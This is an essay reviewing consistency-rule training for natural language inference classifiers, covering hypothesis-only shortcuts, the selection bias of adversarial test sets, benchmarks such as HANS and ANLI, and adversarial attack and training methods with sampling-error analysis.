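A classifier that reads only the hypothesis can change its answer inconsistently when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. Suppose it answers contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a clue such as "nobody" or "sleeping". If only one of the two sentences contains a clue, it will answer contradiction when that sentence is the hypothesis, but not when it is the premise.

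A classifier that reads only the hypothesis, and predicts contradiction whenever it contains a clue, would often change its answer when the two sentences are swapped. If a fifth of all sentences contain a clue, both sentences do in 4% of random pairs and exactly one does in 32%. Of the pairs that the classifier called a contradiction in at least one order, it would therefore call 89% a contradiction in only one. Ordinary BERT also predicted contradiction for about a fifth of random caption pairs, but the corresponding figure was 60%, so it cannot have been reading only the hypothesis.

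The two-sentence rules thus discourage the hypothesis-only shortcut but not symmetric word overlap. They may not eliminate even the hypothesis-only shortcut, because a model could satisfy symmetry by answering contradiction whenever *either* sentence contains "nobody", which extends the shortcut to both sentences instead of replacing it.

This argument is based on simple, invented classifiers, not on experiments with trained models. The nearest experiment is in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018), which swapped the sentences in test pairs and compared the models' answers with the original labels. A reversed entailment is usually neutral, because the hypothesis tends to be less specific than the premise. Five models without the rules labelled only 8–42% of the reversed entailments as entailment. Minervini and Riedel's rule-trained model labelled 86.0%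 of them as entailment, about the same as the 85.4% in the original order. A classifier that relied on symmetric overlap would also answer similarly in both orders.

Wang and colleagues did not test the same model trained without the rules, so their results cannot show that the rules caused this. They ran the published code with its default settings, and the resulting model averaged about 77% across the three labels, below any of the SNLI scores that Minervini and Riedel reported. Its accuracy on contradictions also fell from 75.1% to 64.6% after the swap, which symmetry training should have prevented. Perhaps the training did not work properly in this run.

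### What transitivity can and cannot catch

Transitivity can expose symmetric word overlap. Take three sentences:

- A dog chases a cat.
- A dog chases a man.
- A horse chases a man.

The first two have an overlap of 0.6, and so do the last two, so the classifier predicts entailment for both pairs. The first and third have an overlap of only 0.33, so it does not predict entailment for them. These predictions violate transitivity, and both predicted entailments are wrong.

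The girl-and-ball sentences produce the same pattern. "The girl plays with a red ball" has an overlap of 0.86 with "The girl plays with a ball," which has an overlap of 0.5 with "The girl plays." The first and last sentences have an overlap of only 0.43. Here the two predicted entailments are correct, and the mistake is the failure to predict the third. The violation indicates an error in both cases, but the right correction is different.

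Moving the cut-off does not remove the problem. Suppose a sentence has ten different words, and each step replaces one of them with a new word. Neighbouring sentences have an overlap of 0.82, but after ten steps the last sentence shares no words with the first. With a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier predicts entailment at every step but not from the first sentence to the last, so it must break transitivity somewhere in the chain. Higher cut-offs fail in the same way on longer sentences. A training program still has to find such chains, which are rare among random captions.

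A slightly different shortcut breaks none of the rules. Suppose a classifier answers entailment when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and neutral otherwise. It obeys self-entailment because every sentence contains its own words. It obeys transitivity because if the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and the second all the words of the third, then the first contains all the words of the third. It obeys the other six rules because it never answers contradiction.

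*Focus On Facts* describes entailment as a relation in which the premise's facts include all the hypothesis's facts. The classifier applies this relation to words instead of facts. Inclusion works the same way for both, so no amount of training on the eight rules could distinguish word inclusion from fact inclusion. That requires labelled pairs or a test such as HANS.

### Splitting a hypothesis into smaller claims

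Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, measured accuracy and consistency separately on newer models. They used a language model to split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into atomic claims, each stating one piece of information. In one pair, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand." The claims include "There are two people," which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are men," which it contradicts.

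Each model first judged the whole pair. It then checked which claims the hypothesis entailed, and judged the premise against each of those. The answers count as consistent if they follow these rules:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every claim.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts at least one claim.
- If the pair is neutral, at least one claim is neutral and the premise contradicts none of them.

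The first rule is transitivity, and part of the third is rule 7. The second is not strictly valid. "A woman is wearing either a hat or a scarf but not both" contradicts "She is wearing a hat and a scarf," but it doesn't contradict "She is wearing a hat" or "She is wearing a scarf" on its own. Such cases are presumably rare in SNLI.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency when right | Consistency when wrong |
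|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% |

GPT-4o mini was the most accurate model, but GPT-4o was more consistent. The difference in accuracy is only 13 pairs, so it could easily be due to chance. The last column, which is more informative, shows that GPT-4o's answers were consistent for about three-quarters of the pairs it got wrong.

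Those percentages correspond to roughly these counts for GPT-4o:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 793 | 92 |
| Wrong | 86 | 29 |

Checking for inconsistencies would flag 121 pairs, of which only 29 were wrong, and would miss the other 86 mistakes. The same check would catch about half of Llama 3 70B's mistakes. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but less so as a model's mistakes become more consistent. Training on the rules could also make it less useful by removing the violations that would have exposed a mistake.

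These figures are somewhat noisy. "Wrong" means the model disagreed with SNLI's label, which is sometimes debatable. The test procedure also creates some inconsistencies. In one example, GPT-4o wrongly judged that "The man is riding on the sidewalk" does not entail the claim about the sidewalk, so the test dropped that claim. The premise entailed all the remaining claims, so the model's neutral answer for the whole pair counted as inconsistent. Srikanth and Rudinger found a wrongly rejected claim in six of the 50 inconsistent cases they checked.

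Another method derived each label from the model's answers about the claims. This guaranteed that the whole answer agreed with its parts, but it lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 8.5 points. GPT-4o dropped from 88.5% to 81.9%. Accuracy fell because the answers about single claims were less reliable than the answers about whole sentences.

*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) found a smaller accuracy loss of 0.6 to 0.8 points for four models trained on NLI data. But 89% of the hypotheses in that test contained only one claim, so splitting them could hardly change anything. If the whole loss came from the remaining 1,057 pairs, accuracy on those pairs fell by about six or seven points.

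Accuracy and consistency still don't always change together in more recent models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 was far more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini, although both got the same share of the basic questions right. Turning on reasoning mode lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without making it more consistent overall, which was not the case for GPT-5.4-mini.

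### Checks to run after training

These checks need the original model, a copy trained for equally long without the rules, and the rule-trained model:

1. **Compare the label distributions.** Count each model's answers on the same unlabelled pairs, in both orders. A large rise in neutral answers is a reason to label some of the changed pairs by hand, after deciding whether unrelated sentences count as neutral or contradictory.
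2. **Report both violation rates for every rule.** Include the number of cases where the "if" part holds. If the global rate falls much further than the conditional one, the model is mostly avoiding the "if" part. It also helps to keep the set of pairs fixed, for example by swapping human-labelled contradictions and counting how many the model still recognises. A model cannot improve that score by predicting fewer contradictions.
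3. **Measure accuracy for each label.** SNLI's test set has about 3,300 contradictions. If a model starts calling 150 of them neutral but corrects 150 mistakes on neutral pairs, its overall accuracy stays the same while its accuracy on contradictions falls by nearly five points. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy.
4. **Test for shortcuts directly.** Reverse some entailments that people have labelled neutral in the new order, and count how often the model still answers entailment. To test for a hypothesis-only shortcut, replace every premise with an unrelated sentence. De Paiva and colleagues did this with "Right adjoints preserve limits" for all 279 of their mathematical pairs, and four large language models answered neutral almost every time. A model that always answers neutral would also pass this last test, so it is only informative alongside the accuracy for each label.

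## Measuring robustness on pairs the method selected

Rule-based training produces its largest gains on test sets made up of a model's own worst rule violations. On one of these sets, Minervini and Riedel raised cBiLSTM's accuracy by 41 points, while its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set hardly changed. The way they chose the pairs affects how much of that gain is real robustness.

### The nine test sets

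Minervini and Riedel gave every SNLI test pair a score by adding up its inconsistency losses for rules 1 to 4, with the sentences in both orders. The score doesn't use the pair's label. They took the 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs with the highest scores, added a copy of each with the sentences swapped, and labelled the swapped copies by hand. Doing this for DAM, ESIM and cBiLSTM produced nine sets. They then tested all three models on every set, before and after training with the rules:

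| Model that chose the pairs | Pairs chosen | DAM | ESIM | cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 100 | 47.4% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 89.1% | 56.3% → 85.4% |
| DAM | 500 | 47.9% → 79.2% | 74.6% → 86.0% | 60.0% → 80.4% |
| DAM | 1,000 | 51.7% → 79.4% | 76.9% → 85.1% | 61.8% → 78.7% |
| ESIM | 100 | 55.7% → 71.4% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 47.9% → 74.0% |
| ESIM | 500 | 60.9% → 72.2% | 58.7% → 76.0% | 53.2% → 70.5% |
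| ESIM | 1,000 | 60.9% → 70.1% | 60.8% → 73.3% | 53.7% → 65.4% |
| cBiLSTM | 100 | 81.5% → 93.0% | 87.0% → 96.5% | 51.5% → 92.5% |
| cBiLSTM | 500 | 77.4% → 89.0% | 84.3% → 91.9% | 52.8% → 88.4% |
| cBiLSTM | 1,000 | 75.3% → 86.0% | 82.1% → 88.5% | 53.2% → 83.6% |

The relative improvement of up to 79.6% in the paper's abstract is cBiLSTM's rise from 51.50% to 92.50% on its own 100 worst pairs (92.5 / 51.5 = 1.796). DAM rose from 47.40% to 83.33% on its own worst pairs, a gain of 36 points, or 75.8% in relative terms.

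### Why the starting scores are close to 50%

A model can hardly score above 50% on its own worst violations. If its answers for the two orders of a pair break rule 2, 3 or 4, and the correct labels obey those rules, at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

DAM's score of 47.40% on its smallest set is close to the 50% limit. The percentages for that set are consistent with 192 labelled pairs, which would be 96 SNLI pairs and their swapped copies. Perhaps the other four of the 100 original pairs had no majority label. DAM then labelled 91 of the 192 pairs correctly, when at most 96 could be correct. Almost any model with enough severe violations would get a similar score on pairs selected this way, however accurate it was on other pairs.

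ESIM and cBiLSTM scored slightly above 50% on their own 100 worst pairs. A pair can also rank among the worst through rule 1, if the model predicts that one of the sentences does not entail itself. Both of the model's answers about the pair could then be right. Some of the hand labels may also break symmetry. ESIM scored higher on the larger sets, probably because it had too few violations to fill them. If it broke the rules as often on the test pairs as on the training pairs, the whole test set would contain only about 750 violations.

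The limit doesn't apply after training, because nobody searched for the new model's violations. The comparison therefore tests the original model on its own worst pairs, but the new model on pairs selected for the original model's mistakes.

A model can score much higher on a fixed set of adversarial examples built against another model without being any more robust. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this with film reviews in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They used TextFooler to build a test set against one BERT model, which scored 5.7% on it. When they fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed, the new model scored 45.4%. Its accuracy fell to 3.5% when they ran TextFooler again, this time against the new model.

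The effect should be smaller for Minervini and Riedel's sets, though there are clear signs of it. TextFooler edits each text until it fools one model, whereas their sets contain ordinary SNLI pairs that may be hard for any model. Before training with the rules, cBiLSTM was five points less accurate than DAM on SNLI, yet it beat DAM by 9 to 12 points on the three sets selected using DAM. On cBiLSTM's 100 worst pairs, DAM and ESIM scored 30.0 and 35.5 points higher than cBiLSTM without having trained on the rules. They are also more accurate than cBiLSTM on SNLI as a whole, but by a smaller margin.

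Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the same bias across 18 pretrained models. They used each model in turn to filter easy examples out of a test set, then ranked all 18 on what was left. Nearly every model fell several places when it had done the filtering, and none rose. They advise against using a model to measure the difficulty of a set it helped select. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further and calls absolute scores on sets built from a model's failures "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

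Selection can't explain everything, though, because removing violations doesn't by itself take a model far above 50%. Suppose DAM answers contradiction in one order and neutral in the other, and training makes the answers match but picks one of those two labels at random. If the correct label is the same in both orders, the new model gets either both right or both wrong, which averages 50%. DAM's 83.33% means that most of its repairs chose the correct label. It might have done this by favouring whichever label was most common in the set, but Minervini and Riedel don't give the label counts needed to check.

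### Pairs that another model chose

The gains on sets chosen by a different model are much better evidence. ESIM, for example, went from 72.40% to 89.06% on the 100 pairs chosen by DAM. Those pairs were not selected for ESIM's mistakes, so the 50% limit doesn't apply to its starting score.

Accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons of this kind, by between 6.5 and 29.2 points. For the smallest sets, the average gain was 18 points on another model's pairs and 34 points on a model's own. This difference suggests that the headline figures are far too high, though it doesn't isolate the selection effect, because the sets also differ in difficulty.

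The objection still partly applies to these comparisons. All three models learned from the same data and share some mistakes, so a set of DAM's violations probably contains more of ESIM's violations than a random set would. The models had also trained for ten extra epochs, with no control for that.

The comparison I would lean on... is between the rule-trained cBiLSTM and the original ESIM on DAM's 100 pairs.

 

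Neither model was used to select those pairs. ESIM was six points more accurate than cBiLSTM on SNLI, yet cBiLSTM scored 85.4% on these pairs and ESIM scored 72.4%. General ability can't explain cBiLSTM's lead, and the extra epochs probably can't either, since they barely changed its SNLI accuracy. Training on the rules seems to have taught cBiLSTM something specific about pairs in both orders.

### Do violations transfer between architectures?

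Minervini and Riedel conclude that adversarial pairs transfer, meaning pairs that cause errors in one model also cause errors in models with a different design. Their numbers support this for only some combinations of models.

Each model's 100 worst pairs are also in its two larger sets. If the model's violations transfer, those 100 pairs should be harder for the other models than the full 1,000. This is true of ESIM's pairs, with DAM scoring 55.7% on the worst 100 and 60.9% on all 1,000. But cBiLSTM's worst 100 were easier for ESIM, which scored 87.0% on them and 82.1% on all 1,000. Many of those 100 pairs may reflect a weakness peculiar to cBiLSTM, such as its frequent failure to predict that a sentence entails itself.

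Swapped pairs are also harder than ordinary ones even when no method has selected them. When Wang and colleagues swapped every SNLI test pair, assuming that the labels stayed the same, ESIM's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 70.1% on contradictions and from 80.1% to 72.0% on neutral pairs. With the entailments included, their figures imply that ESIM would score at most about 77% on a random set of pairs and their swapped copies. Its 72–77% on the sets chosen by DAM is hardly worse, so DAM's violations transferred weakly to ESIM, while ESIM's transferred strongly to both other models. This makes sense because ESIM is the most accurate of the three, and weaker models are likely to fail on the pairs it fails on.

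Wang and colleagues' test also comes closest to an outside check on unselected pairs, and its results are less favorable to the rules. The rule-trained model did worse than ESIM on the swapped contradictions, though its training run may have gone wrong.

### Sampling error

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DAM's 47.40% on 192 pairs has a standard error of 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 54%. ESIM's gain of 16.7 points on the same pairs has a standard error of about 3.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 24 points.

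A pair and its swapped copy are not independent, however. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. If a model tends to get both orders right or both wrong, the true standard error is larger than one that assumes independence, by a factor of up to 1.41 for groups of two. Even with the full factor of 1.41, all 18 gains on other models' pairs are more than twice their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

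Clustering can also make the standard error smaller. If DAM never got both orders of a pair right before training, the clustered standard error of its 47.40% score is only 1.1 points, because the selection of pairs left the score little room to vary.

The usual interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, tends to be too narrow on small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations with 100 questions that a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The choice of interval matters most when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For ESIM's 96.5% on 200 pairs, the usual interval is 94.0–99.0% and the Wilson interval is 93.0–98.3%.

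None of these intervals accounts for the choice of settings. Minervini and Riedel tried four values of $\lambda$ and don't explain how they chose the value used for each reported score. Using those same scores to choose $\lambda$ could inflate a gain by up to about one standard error.

### The same rules in training and testing

Rules 1 to 4 selected the test pairs, and the models had trained on those same rules. These pairs show whether the training carries over to new sentences, but they can't show whether it helps with other kinds of mistakes.

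The hand labels may depend on the rules as well. If a pair is labelled a contradiction in SNLI, an annotator who believes in symmetry will label the swapped copy a contradiction without much thought. A model that obeys symmetry is then scored as correct, even where a reader who saw only the swapped copy might choose neutral. The caption pair about the train station and the skateboarders is a likely example, because it is a contradiction only under the same-scene convention. Minervini and Riedel don't report how many people labelled the copies or whether those people knew the original labels.

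Hard pairs are also more likely to be disputed. Phang and colleagues found that filtering SNLI and MultiNLI with stronger models left pairs on which human annotators agreed less. The pairs that make a model most inconsistent could have the same problem. This would be easy to check because most SNLI test pairs have five human labels.

### TUNAS: repeating the attack

In *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack* (2023), Lin, Liu and colleagues ran a new attack on their models after training them. They looked for universal strings, which are short hypotheses that a model labels as entailed by almost every premise. RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, labeled "a exceeds lowly herein1974" as entailed by every premise in the validation set.

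The program labels each of these strings neutral without human help, because hardly anything follows from every premise except truisms such as "something exists". To find a string, it starts from a random hypothesis, uses the model's gradient to pick 20 promising replacements for each word, tries them on 256 premises and keeps the best. The training method, TUNAS, repeats this search 40 times during fine-tuning and adds the strings it finds to the training data.

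Lin and colleagues then ran the search again on the finished BERT models. The 500 strings it found had an average success rate below 5%, compared with more than 79% for ordinary models, and accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. A lucky change of seed can't produce this result, because the new search could find weaknesses specific to each model.

The average understates the models' vulnerability, though, since an attacker needs only one good string. The best string fooled the ordinary BERT models on about 99–100% of premises and the TUNAS models on 27–39%. This is still a large improvement, and some of the remaining successes may not be model errors, because the best string against one TUNAS model, "human person played outside", does follow from some SNLI captions.

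The benefit shrank as the attacks became less like the training strings. TUNAS trains on strings of five to seven words, and it also helped against strings of up to 23 words. Against grammatical sentences taken from SNLI, it lowered the attacks' success rate by only 31% for the base version of BERT and 21% for the large version.

Lin and colleagues also searched for strings to fool the model on a single premise. For "A young man is standing staring at something," the TUNAS model gave "foss staringthating." an 86% probability of entailment. Its strings were usually more sensible, and people found them more related to the premise than the ordinary model's strings in 84% of judgements. But the researchers don't report how often this attack produced a real mistake. They also looked only for false entailments. Earlier work that they cite found that putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis makes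 SNLI models answer contradiction more than 99% of the time, but the researchers didn't test whether TUNAS helps with that.

### A sounder test

Rerunning the old attack is necessary but may not be enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with attacks designed for those defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence can make an attack's search fail without removing the weaknesses, for example by making the gradients useless.

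Rule-based training could have a similar effect. A model can reduce its inconsistency loss by becoming less confident, and the edit search, which looks for a large loss, can then miss pairs where the model still breaks a rule. For example, if the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.45 with the sentences in one order and 0.30 with them swapped, the symmetry loss is only 0.15, but its answers may still break the rule. A search against the trained model should therefore look for answers that break the rules, however small the loss.

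Ordinary classifiers have many weaknesses that a new attack can find. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that changes up to three tokens in a hypothesis. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and below 1% on MultiNLI. In one example, replacing the final full stop with the letter "g" changed the prediction from entailment to neutral. They used an automatic similarity score instead of human readers to check that the edits preserved meaning, so some edits may have changed the correct label. They didn't attack any rule-trained models.

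A fair test of rule-based training needs the original model, a control trained for equally long without the rules, and the rule-trained model. It could go like this:

1. **Hold back some rules and attacks.** For example, train on symmetry and test on transitivity. Holding back rules 3 and 4 would achieve nothing, because they follow from symmetry. Keep at least one type of attack, such as word replacement, out of training as well.
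2. **Attack every model from the same starting pairs.** Choose perhaps 500 pairs at random and give the search the same amount of computation for each model. Then count the starting pairs from which it finds a violation. Comparing accuracy on each model's own 100 worst pairs would not work, because any model with enough violations would score about 50%. With several attacks, count a starting pair as a failure if any of them succeeds, which is how *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests combining attacks.
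3. **Label the new pairs blind.** Mix the pairs found against all three models with some random swapped pairs. Several people should label them without knowing where a pair came from, which order was the original or what any model answered. They need to agree on the same-scene convention first.
4. **Test every model on every set.** This separates mistakes that the models share from those peculiar to the model under attack, and the random swapped pairs show how the models do without any selection.
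5. **Report the gains with intervals.** Compare the models on the same pairs, and treat everything that comes from one starting pair as a single cluster. This matters more when a search produces many variants of one sentence. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the simple ones when the same item was sampled repeatedly. With 500 starting pairs and a failure rate near 50%, each model's rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

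## Testing on harder examples made by others

A test set built by others has a clear advantage over a set of a model's own violations, because its makers chose the pairs without using the consistency rules or the rule-trained model. Four such sets are commonly used for NLI, and they reveal different mistakes.

### HANS: the same words with a different meaning

HANS tests for three shortcuts based on word overlap, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, define like this:

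| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | A mistake this causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" |

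For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A program made 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. The nouns mostly refer to people, such as doctors and lawyers, who could plausibly do any of the actions in the sentences to each other, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds absurd.

BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got nearly all the entailments right but did far worse than guessing on the non-entailments, which made up the other half of the examples. It was right 0% of the time when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

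The word-inclusion classifier described earlier breaks none of the eight rules, but it would score exactly 50% on HANS because it would get every entailment example right and every other example wrong.

The overall HANS score can mislead, though, because HANS counts both neutral and contradiction answers as non-entailment. A model that starts answering neutral more often will improve on the non-entailment half, where ordinary models fail, even if it has learned nothing about word order. Tests of rule-trained models on HANS should therefore report the two halves separately.

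DAM ignores word order, so no training data could teach it to distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge." *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* demonstrates this with pairs written and labelled by a program, which put SNLI hypotheses into the passive, then swapped subject and object to turn entailments into contradictions. For example, "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella." Before training on such pairs, DAM, ESIM and a pretrained transformer got only 1–5% of the reversed sentences right. Afterwards, ESIM and the transformer got 98–99%, but DAM got 50%.

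Those high scores don't prove that the models learned grammar. A classifier that read only the hypothesis got 96% of the reversed sentences right, presumably because reversal can produce implausible sentences, such as one in which an umbrella uses a woman. When the program swapped people's names instead, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 16%. After training, ESIM and the transformer reached only 62% and 75% on the name-swapped examples, with a test set of just 69 pairs.

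### Changing a single word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by changing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar" because both sentences are assumed to describe the same scene. Three crowd workers checked each pair. Models trained on SNLI have already seen every new word.

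The pairs are easier for people than SNLI, with estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. But the accuracy of ESIM, trained on SNLI, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and that of DAM fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%.

ESIM seems to have learned contradictions separately for each pair of words. Its accuracy was 98.5% when the two words had appeared on opposite sides of at least 100 contradictions in training, but only 40.2% when they never had.

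Symmetry can't supply this missing knowledge, because a model can satisfy it by answering neutral in both orders.

The set is also very unbalanced, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any system Glockner and colleagues tested. They advise using the set only alongside SNLI's own test set. The set complements HANS well, because a model that always answered "neutral" would score 50% on HANS but only 0.6% here.

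### The stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built six automatic tests, each aimed at one weakness. Two require some reasoning, one about antonyms and one about numbers, and a third adds spelling errors. The other three add words that don't change the correct label but disrupt the model's predictions, by increasing word overlap, introducing a negation or making one sentence much longer than the other. The word-overlap test, for instance, appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis.

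By 2019, larger models had improved a lot on some of these tests but much less on others. Nie and colleagues list an earlier model's scores as 14.4% on antonyms and 50.0% on word overlap, both on the matched version. Their RoBERTa model, trained on several datasets including ANLI, scored 85.9% and 67.4%.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) trained ESIM and DAM on a small number of stress-test examples. This was enough to close the accuracy gap between stress-test pairs and ordinary pairs on the word-overlap and negation tests. It made little difference on the spelling-error and length tests. On the number test, it closed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original dataset. A low stress-test score may therefore mean only that the training data lacked a certain kind of sentence.

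Rule-based training could supply some of those sentences. A hypothesis and the same hypothesis with "and true is true" added entail each other, so the consistency rules require the premise to have the same relation to both. A program could therefore generate these pairs and penalise any difference between the model's predictions without knowing the label. But the word-overlap test would then no longer be independent of the training method.

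### ANLI: people against models

For ANLI, a worker saw a short passage and a target label, then tried to write a hypothesis with that label that would fool a model. After each try, the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the examples that fooled the model, and only those that passed went into the test sets.

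| Round | Model under attack | Source of the premises | Human-written training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 1,200 |

Workers found it harder to fool the models in later rounds, as the share of their examples that produced a verified model error fell from 18% in the first round to 8–9% in the later ones.

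ANLI tests many faults at once. Nie and colleagues examined 500 development pairs from each round and found that 58% needed outside knowledge or reasoning about facts. Pairs involving numbers were also common in the first two rounds, such as those that required working out somebody's age from two dates.

The selection problem from the previous section applies here too. BERT scored 0% on round 1 because every test pair was chosen for having fooled it. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 47.6% on that round but only 25.4% and 22.1% on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa models, which is below the 33% expected from guessing.

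ANLI's hypotheses also contain some clues to the labels. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all their data but showed it only the hypotheses, it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. With the premises it scored 48.9% and 44.4%, only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher.

Current large language models do much better, but ANLI is still difficult for several of them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports these scores:

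| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (first 400 items of each) | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |

All four score lower on MultiNLI than RoBERTa, which reached about 91% in 2019. This is probably more because RoBERTa had learned MultiNLI's labelling habits from hundreds of thousands of examples than because the four lack ability. ANLI also seems harder to solve from incomplete text. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 26% on ANLI.

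The scores above for the other three test sets are for models from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how current models would perform.

### Learning from human attackers

The two central studies of rule-based training used none of these four sets. Minervini and Riedel tested their models on SNLI, MultiNLI and their own nine sets of violations, and Li and colleagues used SNLI, MultiNLI and groups of captions. We therefore have to infer from other methods whether their training helps on harder examples.

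The most relevant experiment, by Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether training on automatically generated attacks protects a model against human ones. They trained a BERT-large classifier first on SNLI and MultiNLI, then on the human attacks from ANLI's first round. They also trained a generator on those attacks, used it to produce many more, and trained the classifier on these too. They then tested the classifier on all three rounds, and its training data included nothing from rounds 2 and 3.

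The generator was T5, chosen partly because it was about as good at NLI as the classifier. The gains therefore shouldn't come from a stronger teacher, which is the problem with most pseudo-label methods.

They used T5 in two ways. In direct imitation (DI), they trained T5 to write the human hypothesis from the premise and label, then had it write up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise. Imitation with controlled exploration (ICE) adds a small classifier that reads the text as T5 writes it. After each token, ICE adjusts T5's internal state to make the desired label more likely. ICE mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks. For example, it combined one about the population of Nassau County with another about a ski resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

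For comparison, Sinha and colleagues tried three attacks that start from the round 1 pairs without learning how people attack. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, and CT-GAN uses a neural network to write new hypotheses. They also trained both of their own generators on ordinary pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

| Generated training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
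|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| DI from ordinary pairs | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE from ordinary pairs | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| DI from human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE from human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The paper's headline gains on the unseen rounds are from 32.5% to 43.4% with ICE and from 29.4% to 40.2% with DI. Both methods helped on every round.

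All five alternatives lowered the model's accuracy on round 1, by 9 to 21 points, and four of the five lowered it on round 2. None lowered it on round 3, but the model was already doing worse than chance there.

This is the strongest evidence against relying purely on self-generated examples. The two DI rows are especially useful because they differ only in the generator's training data. DI added 6.6 and 10.8 points on the unseen rounds when the generator was trained on human attacks, but when it was trained on ordinary pairs, DI lowered the round 2 score by 4.4 points and added nothing on round 3.

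The experiment also casts doubt on choosing training pairs by how strongly they fool the model. Among correctly labelled examples, TextFooler's edits fooled the classifier 98% of the time and ICE's 88%, yet training on TextFooler's edits didn't help. The edit search for rule violations uses a similar criterion, keeping whatever produces the largest loss. A large loss reveals a weakness in the model, but human attackers may not use that weakness.

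### How far the result reaches

Sinha and colleagues didn't test rule-based pairs or an inconsistency loss, and the worst failures they found may not carry over to either. When they checked 100 of TextFooler's edits by hand, only 51 still had the correct label. An inconsistency loss avoids this problem because it never copies a label.

Something else may have gone wrong with the TextFooler model, because its accuracy fell to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MultiNLI, while random guessing would get about 33%. Wrong labels can't easily explain this, since only 39% of DI's labels were correct and the DI model still scored 74% on SNLI. The TextFooler result is therefore not a safe example of how word replacement normally performs.

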